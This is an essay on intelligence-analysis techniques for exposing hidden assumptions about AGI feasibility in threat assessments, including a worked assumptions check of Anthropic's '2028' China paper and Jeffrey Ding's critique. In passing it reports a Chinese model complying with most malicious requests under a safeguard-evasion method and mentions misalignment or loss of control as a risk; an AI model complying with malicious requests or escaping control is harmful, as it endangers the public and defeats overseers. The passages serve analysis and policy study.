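# Structured analytic techniques for stating assumptions about AGI feasibility in threat assessments

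## How beliefs about AGI enter a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a written judgment of what a rival can do, what it intends to do, what it may be able to do later, and what would follow. Governments commission them on missile forces, navies and terrorist groups, and the US intelligence agencies publish a general one every year. Analysts now write them about AI programs too, most often China's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Well-informed people disagree about when anyone could build it, by what route, and what would count as having done so. Missile analysts seldom have this problem, because missiles exist and engineers agree on how they work.

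An analyst has some opinion on those questions before studying the rival. Expressed as a number, that opinion is a feasibility prior, the probability the analyst gives to AGI being achievable by a stated date before weighing any evidence about a particular rival. Analysts often leave this number out of the assessment, and often they have never worked it out. The opinion is then an inherited assumption, a premise that a judgment depends on but that its author took from colleagues, an earlier paper or the news without stating or testing it. Readers cannot tell how much of a conclusion about Beijing depends on that assumption about machine learning.

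Structured analytic techniques are written step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible to others. Four suit the problem of stating assumptions about AGI feasibility. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the premises a judgment needs and test each one. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), they rate every item of evidence against every candidate explanation. In a timeline-conditional estimate, they give a separate probability for each assumed date of AGI's arrival. In alternative futures analysis, they describe several distinct futures and the signs that would show which one is happening. To use any of these techniques well, an analyst has to know where the belief about AGI enters the argument.

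### Four sentences about Country B

The following invented passage resembles those found in threat assessments: "Country B's laboratories are about a year behind the leaders. Its government is determined to win in AI. It will probably reach AGI in the early 2030s. It would then hold a decisive military advantage over its neighbours."

The claim that Country B is a year behind in capability makes sense only if there is one path to AGI and both countries are on it. If AGI turns out to need robots that learn from the physical world, or a method nobody has found yet, a year's lag in language models measures very little. The claim about intent depends on what "win" means. A government that wants AI in every factory and hospital also wants to win, so the claim is alarming only if the prize is assumed to be AGI. The date is mostly the analyst's general forecast for AGI, pushed back about a year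 for Country B's lag, though it reads like a finding about Country B. The word "decisive" depends on a view of what AGI would be useful for.

Beliefs about AGI also shape careful published work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects separate papers, written for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, on how a race to AGI would affect stability between states. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. She argues that the danger comes from the long period before then, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so she favors fast, open development. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He sees speed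 itself as the danger, because companies and states in a hurry cut corners on safety.

The two recommendations conflict partly because they assume different dates for AGI. Brundage's argument about corner-cutting would still hold if AGI arrived somewhat later. Kreps's argument depends more on her dates, because if AGI were two years away, the murky interval would be short whatever governments did. But she states the 15-to-30-year window under a heading for definitions and assumptions, so a reader can substitute another number and see how much of her argument still holds. A threat assessment should let its readers do the same.

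*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes no judgment on whether or when AGI will emerge. It stipulates a world in which AGI is imminent or already here and bases its analysis on that premise. The report states this premise openly, but a reader who wants to know how much to worry still needs a probability from another source.

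### Six claims inside "AGI is feasible"

People say "AGI is feasible" as though it were one proposition. For an assessment of a rival it contains at least six:

1. Someone can build AGI by a given date.
2. The rival can build it with its own chips, talent and methods.
3. The rival's leaders believe this.
4. They are acting on the belief.
5. Success would turn into military or economic power.
6. Outsiders could see it happening.

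A threat assessment can rest on several claims about AGI. One can easily be true while another is false, and different evidence bears on each. Whether anyone can build AGI by 2035 is a question about technology, and no source inside a rival's government can settle it. Analysts probably take this claim from others more often than any other, since someone who has spent a career on one country has had little reason to research it.

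Assessing the rival's means, such as chip purchases, graduates and data centers, is closer to ordinary intelligence work, but the analyst still needs a theory of how AGI comes about to know what to count. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that China backs "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, drones and other physical agents, partly for commercial reasons and partly as a path to AGI. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* contrasts this with the large models that US developers favor. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities both push Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. An analyst who counts only chips for training large models will conclude that China is behind, which may be right but depends on an assumption about the route to AGI.

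The assumed benefits of AGI deserve more skepticism than they usually get. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable. One of the five mechanisms in the CNAS framework, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, could leave the state that built AGI worse off. James Fearon, another contributor to the RAND volume, contends that AGI would not give any state a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defense against one. If Fearon is right, the claim of "decisive military advantage" fails against a nuclear-armed neighbor even when every other claim on the list holds.

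A threat assessment also depends on how visible the analyst expects progress toward AGI to be. Analysts can count missiles and track deployments to assess nuclear forces, but progress in AI, as Kreps points out, sits in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She nonetheless assumes that governments will be able to follow one another's progress through published evaluations and the scale of training, and suggests tracking computing power and energy use to help them. CNAS is less sure, and allows that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable. A lack of evidence that AGI has been built is reassuring only if the analyst assumes that its arrival would be visible.

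Sometimes the question an analyst is given already contains assumptions about AGI. *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a Defense Intelligence Agency training booklet for US military analysts, lists badly framed questions. "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" presupposes that Iraq has WMD, and "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?" presupposes the attack. A question such as "What will China do once it has AGI?" has the same flaw. An analyst who accepts its wording has already accepted assumptions about the date, means and effort involved in China's getting AGI.

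### The analyst's belief and the rival's

Mirror imaging is the best-known way that analysts confuse their own beliefs with a rival's. Artner, Girven and Bruce describe it in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as the inclination to assume that foreign leaders would behave much as we imagine our own would in similar circumstances. With AGI, the analyst makes this error by assuming that the rival expects the same technological future.

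Suppose an analyst in Country A is convinced that large language models will reach AGI within three years. Country B's leaders seldom mention AGI and spend their money on factory robots and on putting modest models into hospitals and tax offices. The analyst reasons that anyone competent can see AGI coming, that B's leaders are competent, and that their silence must therefore hide a secret program. The analyst concludes that Country B is "very likely concealing an AGI effort." No report of concealment supports this conclusion. The only evidence is the leaders' near silence about AGI, which would look the same if they did not expect AGI at all.

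The evidence on China shows how hard a real case is to assess. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes Chinese officials as concentrating on wide domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer. Experts at a forum in the US Capitol made a similar observation, according to the organizers' report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). They said China's "AI Plus" strategy stresses spreading AI across existing industries, while US firms stress breakthroughs at the frontier. CNAS considered four interpretations of China's behavior and concluded that the truth is probably a mixture of them, with AGI becoming a higher priority for Beijing but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

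Beliefs about AGI also change over time and can differ within a rival country, so an assessment of what "China believes" has to specify who in China holds the belief. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion". Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and it is unclear whether the article signals a change of policy or only the journal's own view. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to expect AGI, but not superintelligence.

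One reasonable objection to keeping the two beliefs strictly apart is that the analyst's view of AGI is some evidence of the rival's view. If AGI is close, the rival's scientists will see much of the evidence the analyst sees and will tell their leaders. The analyst's view does not settle what the rival believes, though, so the argument needs to state the inference from one to the other as a separate step and support it with its own evidence.

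The opposite mistake may be more dangerous. An analyst who thinks AGI is impossible may dismiss a rival's program as harmless. Karl Mueller, also writing in the RAND volume, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. A government that wrongly fears its enemy is about to launch a disarming strike may attack first.

### What counts as AGI

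None of the six claims is true or false until someone defines AGI. The RAND volume left the definition to each contributor. Participants at the Capitol forum complained that inconsistent definitions make risk harder to assess. The Federation of American Scientists cited the example of OpenAI, whose mission statement refers to systems "generally smarter than humans" while its chief executive, Sam Altman, calls AGI "not a super useful term".

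Three current definitions of AGI lead to different assessments of the same rival, such as a hypothetical one with strong software laboratories, few advanced chips and many industrial robots.

| Definition | What the rival most needs | Judgment on the same rival |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks (CNAS) | Breadth; robots matter if "tasks" includes physical work | Later than on the other two definitions, but well placed if physical work counts |
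| Nearly every valuable computer task done better and more cheaply than by people (Brundage) | Enough chips to run models cheaply at scale | Well behind, even if its best model equals anyone's |
| A system that can "automate the process of automation", speeding up AI research itself (a speaker at the forum) | One excellent, well-supplied laboratory | Possibly close, and hard to see from outside |

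The rival is the same in every row, but its date, main weakness and visibility differ, and the advice to a minister would differ too. Chip export controls look like a strong measure under Brundage's definition, but weaker under the forum speaker's if a government can gather its scarce chips in one place.

Some apparent disagreements about timing shrink when the definitions of AGI are compared. Kreps defines AGI as a system capable of autonomous reasoning, learning and planning across multiple cognitive domains, and expects precursors, such as autonomous agents that handle several kinds of data, well before it. Some of those precursors might meet Brundage's definition of AGI. The gap between "15 to 30 years" and "by the end of 2027" is therefore partly a difference in what is being predicted, and an average of the dates would not be a meaningful estimate of either milestone. The forum's participants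 preferred to name specific capabilities, such as the ability to automate research and development or to work unsupervised over long periods, which makes an estimate easier to check later.

### Likelihood, confidence and the prior

US intelligence agencies share a set of rules for expressing uncertainty, Intelligence Community Directive 203. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has made only technical amendments since. In July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' running list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, showed no successor.

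Likelihood is the probability that an event will happen or that a state of affairs holds. Analysts who express it in words must choose from a fixed scale:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
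| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how well supported a judgment is, based on the number and quality of sources, the soundness of the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. A key judgment, one of an assessment's main conclusions, should carry both a confidence level and a likelihood, but an analyst may not put them in the same sentence. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, the agencies' own college, gave an example in a 2019 paper. An analyst could plausibly write "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then state moderate confidence in a separate sentence, but "almost certainly" followed by low confidence makes no sense, because nobody with a poor basis for a judgment can be nearly sure of it. The researchers also thought the scheme was muddled in practice, because much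 the same factors go into both measures, agencies disagree on the criteria, and most products seem to default to "moderate" confidence.

A single confidence rating can be especially misleading in assessments about AGI. An analyst may have excellent reporting on Country B's chip purchases but no considered view on whether more chips lead to AGI. A "high confidence" rating would then apply only to the reporting. It is better to state confidence separately for the evidence about the rival and for the premise about the technology.

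The feasibility prior does its work on the likelihood. Suppose the question is whether Country B will have a military edge from AGI by 2035. Along the main route to that outcome,

P(edge) = P(AGI is buildable by 2035) × P(B's means suffice) × P(B's leaders pursue it) × P(success pays off militarily),

where each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. Two analysts read the same reports and agree on the last three factors: 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to about 0.58. One of them gives 0.9 to AGI being buildable by 2035 and the other gives 0.1. The first arrives at 52 percent, "roughly even chance". The second arrives at 6 percent, "very unlikely". They agree on everything to do with Country B, and a minister who received both papers would suppose that they disagreed about Country B. (The figures are invented. Long products of this sort also tend to come out too low, because each added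 link cuts the total while other routes to the same outcome go uncounted.)

Visibility determines how far an analyst should lower the probability when no evidence turns up, though it does not appear in the product. Suppose an analyst starts at even odds that B is within a year of AGI, sees no sign of it, and assumes there are no false alarms. If a program that close would be detected nine times in ten, the probability should fall to about 9 percent. If it would be detected only one time in five, the probability should fall only to about 44 percent. Readers can therefore learn very little from the statement "we have seen no evidence of an AGI program" unless the assessment also includes an estimate of how likely such a program was to be detected.

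### Where the techniques came from

Directive 203 also covers assumptions, which it defines as suppositions that frame or support an argument. Analysts should state an assumption explicitly when it is the linchpin of an argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators, which are observable events that would alter the judgment. They should also identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when uncertainty is large, when the task is to forecast trends, or when an improbable event would have a great effect. An assessment that depends on AGI usually meets all three conditions.

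However, analysts cannot disclose a premise they have not noticed, and the directive gives no procedure for noticing one. The procedures come from earlier work at the CIA by Richards Heuer. Between 1978 and 1986, Heuer wrote articles for the agency's analysts that drew on cognitive psychology experiments about how people make judgments from incomplete and ambiguous information. The agency collected the articles in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), whose central advice is that analysts should think about how they reach conclusions as well as about the conclusions themselves.

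In the foreword, Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analytical directorate from 1993 to 1996, describes the kind of failure most relevant here. Experts build a logically valid forecast on plausible premises, and nearly everyone agrees with it, but it is dead wrong because one premise was false. In hindsight, the premise often had no evidence behind it and came from an earlier model. New information doesn't necessarily help, because people interpret it through their existing model instead of using it to question that model. Expertise doesn't necessarily help either, and can make matters worse by adding confidence. A prior about AGI feasibility that someone picked up years ago closely fits this description.

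MacEachin had reached this view partly by reading his own directorate's papers. He judged that about a third of those meant to help policymakers had no discernible argument for their judgments, and that another third had bad arguments. His remedy, "linchpin analysis", required analysts to state the assumptions their arguments depended on. The directive's use of the word "linchpin" echoes his term.

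The techniques spread widely only after US agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The commission that investigated concluded that analysts were "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", a passage RAND later quoted. In February 2004 the CIA's head of analysis compared the job to a thousand-piece jigsaw with two hundred pieces and no picture on the box, and called for more contrarian analysis. His remarks open the agency's *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004). Congress legislated on analytic standards the same year, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. Artner and colleagues report that by 2014 a senior officer could say the Defense Intelligence Agency was training all its new analysts in four key techniques. But in 2026 a contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, warned that tradecraft can become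 an exercise done for show, with no connection to the mission.

CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, the standard manual, sorts the techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques, such as the key assumptions check and analysis of competing hypotheses, make assumptions and arguments more transparent. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, for example by appointing a devil's advocate to build the best case against it. Imaginative techniques, such as alternative futures analysis, produce new perspectives and scenarios. The primer has no entry for timeline-conditional estimates, which come more from forecasting than from intelligence training.

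## Listing and testing the key assumptions

A key assumptions check takes one analyst or a small team an hour or two. The CIA's primer recommends it most strongly at the start of a project, and again before anyone settles the final judgments. It has four steps:

1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
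3. Challenge each premise. Ask why it must be true, and whether it would stay true under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises the judgment cannot do without, and note what events or information would undermine each of them.

The main difficulty is finding the unstated premises. Analysts who are asked "what are we assuming?" tend to name only the premises they have already argued about. It helps to set the evidence beside the judgment and write down each premise that was added to get from one to the other. For the forecast that Country B will reach AGI in the early 2030s, this reveals the borrowed date, the single path to AGI, and the less obvious premise that Country B can keep following the leaders at the same distance.

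The primer's further questions are useful for challenging the premises. How confident is the team in a premise, and why? Is it an uncertainty that everyone has been treating as settled? Could it have been true in the past but be less so now? The last question matters a great deal with AI, because an analyst who decided in 2023 what language models would never do may still believe it.

The 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, are a simple teaching example. Investigators were looking for a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the technique, splits this picture into five claims and rates each one. In its ratings, the sniper was very likely, though not certainly, male and acting alone. He was probably white, but ruling out everyone else carried some risk. A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but the Washington suburbs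 had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The ratings were made after the case was solved, so the example proves little about whether a check would have helped at the time. It does show that the investigators were relying on five separate claims, any of which could be wrong while the others were right.

### Who takes part, and what they produce

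An analyst can do the check alone, but people are bad at noticing premises they share with everyone they work with. Another guide also titled *Key Assumptions Check*, which draws on a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, begins the procedure with a group that includes outsiders. For an assessment of an AI program, the most useful outsiders are people with a different view of AGI. A team of China specialists might invite a machine-learning researcher who expects AGI within three years and a historian of technology who expects it to take decades. Each person should list the assumptions alone before the group compares lists, because otherwise the most senior person's list tends to become everyone's.

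The finished product is a table with five columns: the premise, the support for it, the team's confidence in it, the effect on the judgment if it is false, and what would reveal the error. *Worked Examples*, a set of templates for computer-security analysts, has similar columns, including one for a "review trigger", an event that requires the team to look at the premise again. If the team finds little support for a premise, it should keep the premise in the table, relabel it a key uncertainty and look for information about it.

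Teams seldom have time to investigate every row, a problem business planners have also had. *Assumptional Analysis*, a management-science paper, describes a method for uncovering the assumptions behind a strategic plan, analyzing their effect and challenging them. In a 1981 book, Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff later rated each assumption by importance and certainty. Analysts can use the same ratings to work first on the premises that matter most and have the least support.

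### Checking Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper dated May 14, 2026, describes two possible outcomes of AI competition with China. It is in effect a threat assessment, since it covers what Chinese laboratories can do, what the Chinese Communist Party wants from them, and what would follow. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, competes with those laboratories and wants the US government to restrict them further. This is a reason to check the paper's premises, but not evidence that they are false.

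The first step is to write the judgment down. In condensed form, it is: "If the US and its allies act now to close the gaps in their chip export controls and to stop distillation attacks, they can lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If they do not, China will be neck and neck, and authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI." In a distillation attack, as Anthropic uses the term, a laboratory uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a US model's answers and copy its abilities. The milestone in the paper is "transformative AI", which Anthropic associates with a "country of geniuses in a data center", a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

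About two weeks later Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, listed seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in his newsletter ChinAI, and compared them to religious doctrine. His list is a good start on the second step, and the table puts Anthropic's own reasons beside each item. Another team might defend different confidence ratings.

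| Premise on Ding's list | Anthropic's reasons | Confidence | If it is false | What would reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives within two years, so actions in that window decide the contest | Models improve predictably with more computing power, and AI increasingly helps to build new models | Low to moderate | The deadline goes, though tighter controls might still be worthwhile | Progress slows in 2027, or the expected date moves |
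| New capabilities spread almost at once | Military development cycles in Ukraine have shrunk to weeks; China's military already buys commercial AI | Moderate for hacking, low elsewhere | A one-year lead in models gives little extra power by 2028 | Long gaps between a model's release and its routine use |
| With near-equal models, China would win on adoption | Beijing's "AI+" policy and its push for AI in robots | Low | Near-parity is less dangerous | Chinese firms and military units adopt AI more slowly than American ones |
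| There are only two outcomes | None; Anthropic offers the two as illustrations | Low | Preferring one scenario no longer settles the policy | Controls tighten and China catches up anyway |
| Beijing would have had first access to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos | Chinese laboratories are under the party's jurisdiction and control | Moderate | The judgment barely changes | A Chinese laboratory withholds such a model from the state |
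| Chinese laboratories depend on distillation | A state-owned outlet and a former ByteDance researcher describe the practice; US companies complain of it | Moderate | Blocking distillation slows China very little | Chinese models keep pace after US companies shut them out |
| A close race discourages caution | Companies would rush releases, and governments would hesitate to regulate | Moderate | One reason for wanting a lead disappears | Laboratories keep up their safety testing as the gap narrows |

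In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027, and Ding questions why the company now writes about 2028. Ding has worked on AI governance since 2017 and has consistently heard that AGI is two years away. But Anthropic describes 2028 as a year by which it expects transformative AI "to have arrived", which is compatible with an arrival in 2027, so the forecast may not have moved. The introduction to Anthropic's paper says that the company expects transformative AI by 2028, while the summary says only that transformative AI "may be close at hand". A threat assessment would need to resolve this difference, because "expect" suggests better than even odds and "may" could mean almost anything.

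Anthropic also warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest for advantage. If the contest has no end, it is not obvious why two years should decide it. Anthropic answers that a lead compounds because laboratories with more chips run more experiments, find better methods, and increasingly use their best models to build the next ones. The paper's case for urgency therefore depends on compounding as much as on when transformative AI arrives. If leads compound, acting early would still be worthwhile even if transformative AI came in 2033, but otherwise a 2028 lead could be gone by 2031.

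Ding's complaint about the two scenarios seems a little harsh, since Anthropic calls them hypothetical and uses them to show how present policy could shape the future. Still, the policy recommendation depends on the contrast between them, and the paper leaves out several combinations. Controls could tighten while China builds good chips of its own, or loosen while Chinese firms fail to make much use of AI. Ding also doubts that AI will divide into an American system and a Chinese one. Perplexity, an American company, already lets subscribers use a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup.

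The statistics offered for the claim that a close race discourages caution do not match the reasons given for it. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. It also cites a US government test in which a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, against 8 percent for American models. These figures are evidence that Chinese laboratories take less care, but not that any laboratory takes less care when a competitor draws close. Ding cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams' information is private, adding competitors makes things worse at low capability and better at higher capability. He presents this as a premise for researchers to explore more closely, which seems right.

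Ding's replies to two other premises are weaker than they appear. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find and exploit software flaws on its own. In ChinAI, Ding grants that the claim about first access has some validity because Chinese regulations may oblige laboratories to report the flaws they find to the government, though he cites a study that found the regulations ambiguous. He responds to the distillation premise by noting that Anthropic's broad language could hurt American AI developers and that the company recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating books. Neither point addresses whether Chinese laboratories depend on distillation, so that premise remains untested.

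### The premise missing from the list

Ding's list omits an assumption more important than any it includes, that computing power decides who leads in AI. Anthropic's whole policy depends on this assumption. The company writes that talent, data and better algorithms are each "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It cites remarks by Chinese executives that a chip shortage holds them back, and an analysis estimating that Huawei's chip production will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

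Anthropic estimates the American lead over Chinese laboratories at "at least several months", which is small for such a large difference in chips. Its explanation is that Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them in foreign data centers and distill American models. Without these premises, the small gap would suggest that computing power matters less than Anthropic believes, so they all have to stay on the list, including the claim about distillation, which looked like a side issue in the table.

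After the fourth step, the judgment comes down to four premises:

- Computing power decides who has the best models.
- Chinese laboratories keep up mainly through smuggled or rented chips and distillation.
- A lead, once gained, lasts or grows.
- AI will be powerful enough by about 2028, and armies and firms quick enough to use it, for a lead of a year or two to matter.

The list of key assumptions can leave out the claims about first access to Mythos, about caution and about exactly two outcomes, because Anthropic could be wrong about any of them and still reach the same conclusion.

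Ding probably left out computing power because he disputes the timing. Critics usually list the premises they doubt and omit those they share or have no strong view about, so a published critique can supply part of a key assumptions check but should not replace one.

### Ding's own premises

A reader who stops at this point has only swapped Anthropic's assumptions for Ding's. Ding's central premise is that AI will spread the way earlier general-purpose technologies did, meaning technologies such as electricity that find uses across a whole economy. If so, AI's main effect on national power would come ten years from now or later. Chip controls would then look worse, since China would have time to build its own advanced chip industry in response, and the controls' benefits would shrink.

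This assumption has substantial support. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and found that they spread over long periods. Electricity took decades to change armies, and it did so more through communications, transport and logistics than through weapons. ChinAI also describes a recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and its main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked. Ding argues that if a small team at a leading AI company needed that much reorganization, a whole economy or army will need years.

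This evidence supports the premise only if AI resembles the earlier technologies. Factories had to buy new motors and change their layout before they benefited much from electricity, whereas people can use a new model on computers they already own. Ding would presumably reply that reorganizing people is the slow part. The OpenAI example supports that, but it covers only one small team, which did build its product.

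Ding's premise fares worst on the question "Is it true under all conditions?" A ministry may well need a decade to adopt AI throughout its logistics, but a hacking unit of fifty specialists can adopt it without waiting for the rest of the country to change. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped fix more security bugs in the Firefox web browser in one month than were fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic chose the example and it concerns defense, but there is no obvious reason attackers would need much longer to put such a model to use. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and he may be right, but that claim is about who benefits, not how quickly. An assessment should therefore split his premise in two, with a short delay for finding software flaws and a long one for the wider economy and most of the military.

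In a comment under the newsletter, a reader raises a different objection, accusing Ding of dismissing, apart from one sentence, the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. That is slightly unfair, because Ding raises the possibility himself and replies with the OpenAI example. But the example is about how fast organizations can adapt to AI, not how fast the models improve. METR, an independent evaluation group, has since estimated that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

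Ding could accept all of that and keep his conclusion, because better models do not help an army that needs eight years to change its procurement rules. To defeat his argument, the commenter needs a further premise, such as that very capable AI could do the reorganizing itself, or that new companies and military units designed around AI would replace the old ones. History offers little evidence about either, since no earlier technology could do managerial work. Much of the disagreement between Ding and those who expect rapid change is about this premise, and neither side gives a probability for it.

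The leader's head start in wide use equals its head start in models, plus the time the rival needs to put a model to wide use, minus the time the leader needs. The examples here use invented adoption times and a head start in models of 18 months, the middle of Anthropic's range. If both countries need one month, the leader is also 18 months ahead in use, and a rival that adopts twice as fast gains only two weeks. If the leader needs ten years and the rival eight, the rival reaches wide use six months earlier, with later models. If the rival instead needs twelve years, the leader is three and a half years ahead. When adoption is slow, the country that reorganizes faster tends to reach wide use first, and a year's lead in models can easily disappear.

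So Ding's case also assumes that China will adopt AI more slowly than the US. His evidence is that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China lags well behind the US in sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work. Both are relevant, but cloud computing is an older product and Beijing has since made AI adoption a national priority, so the assumption could have been true in the past and be less so now. If AI spreads slowly but China turns out to be good at adopting it, something like Anthropic's darker scenario could come about over a decade or more, and restricting chips would address only part of the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that faster adoption could give China advantages that outweigh weaker models.

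Ding's remark that AGI has been two years away since 2017 is a good reason to distrust the confidence of people who forecast AGI. It is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though, because forecasters in 2017 had never seen a large language model and today's forecasters have very different evidence.

### What RAND found in 63 intelligence papers

Published intelligence seldom contains this kind of reasoning, at least in the samples that Artner and colleagues reviewed for a 2016 RAND pilot study. They looked for any sign of a structured technique in three groups of classified papers.

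| Sample | Papers | Papers with any technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check (1), debate between two teams (1), indicators (1) |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise (1), indicators (1) |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming (1), indicators (1), historical analogies (1) |

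That makes 18 of 63 papers, and only one of them relied on an assumptions check. That paper identified four assumptions behind a judgment that most analysts on the subject shared. For each assumption, it weighed the evidence on both sides, noted gaps in the information, considered what would follow if the assumption was wrong, and looked for signs that it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix gave the confidence in each assumption, recorded dissent, and judged how much the conclusion depended on it. The paper therefore covered the same points as the five-column table in a different layout. Artner and colleagues thought it effective, but doubted that it would suit a senior official who wanted a single most likely outcome.

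The reviewers also found that a memo from the National Intelligence Council, which brings together analysis from across the US agencies, relied on a crucial assumption open to challenge. They thought the memo needed an explicit check of that assumption and at least a brief look at what would follow if it was wrong. The CIA papers with no visible technique generally gave a single forecast in which current trends continued, and left its assumptions unstated and unquestioned. A paper on a rival's AI program would fit this pattern if it simply extended the last two years of progress, or if it assumed that progress was about to stall.

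The study has serious limits, most of which Artner and colleagues point out. The samples were small, and the reviewers did not mean them to represent US intelligence as a whole. Some authors may have checked their assumptions without mentioning it, though the reviewers thought this unlikely in most of the CIA papers, because nearly all of them described their research design. The reviewers rated the papers' quality themselves, knowing which ones used a technique, and did not examine whether any judgment proved accurate. Even a clear difference in quality would not show that checking assumptions caused it, because careful analysts may be more likely both to check their assumptions and to write good papers without doing so.

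Only a controlled test could separate the technique's effect from the effect of who chooses to use it, and nobody seems to have run one. The experiments that Artner and colleagues list cover hypothesis testing, scenarios and devil's advocacy, but not the key assumptions check. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping*, an entry in an online catalogue of reasoning methods, reaches the same conclusion as of June 2026. The entry credits the RAND study to the wrong lead author, so its literature search deserves only moderate trust. It does include a useful warning about practitioners' claim that about one assumption in four "collapses" on careful examination. That figure comes from Randolph Pherson, who has written widely on these techniques, and no traceable study supports it.

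Such a test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same file on an invented AI program, with a false premise about AGI hidden in the background material, and ask only one group to do a key assumptions check. They would then measure how often each group found the premise and whether finding it changed the analysts' estimates.

### How the check goes wrong

The most common complaint about exercises of this kind is that they produce trivial lists. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a 2025 trial in which Scott Roberts had a language model, GPT-4, extract the assumptions from a finished report on North Korean IT workers, giving it the text in pieces. The model produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality" and often missed evidence for them elsewhere in the report. Current models can take in a whole report at once, so missed evidence is probably less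 of a problem now, but long lists still are, and people also produce them without a model's help. By comparison, the CIA paper in the RAND sample had four assumptions. Analysts can remove most of the padding by asking whether any informed person doubts the premise and whether the judgment would change if it were false. "China will still have a government in 2028" fails the first test because no informed person doubts it.

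A group whose members share one view of AGI can do every step correctly and still miss the premise that matters. If everyone believes that larger language models lead to AGI, nobody lists it as an assumption, because they consider it background knowledge. The same happens when everyone thinks AGI is science fiction. Outsiders who might notice the omission can be hard to find. Ding complains in ChinAI that many of the people best placed to criticize Anthropic's paper now work for the company or hope to.

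One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. In the U.S. Army's *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), a manual for intelligence analysts, the advocate picks the assumptions that look easiest to challenge and gathers evidence against them. But academic studies cited by Artner and colleagues found that devil's advocacy does not necessarily make people reconsider, and sometimes leaves them more confident in their original view. Someone who sincerely holds the opposing view is probably a better choice than a colleague assigned to argue it.

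Teams can also mistake their ratings for measurements. "Moderate" in a table looks like a finding, but it is a judgment by the same people who held the assumption. Ratings also become outdated. The Defense Intelligence Agency tells its analysts to review their information periodically so that assumptions do not come to be treated as fact, and for AI, a year between reviews is probably too long.

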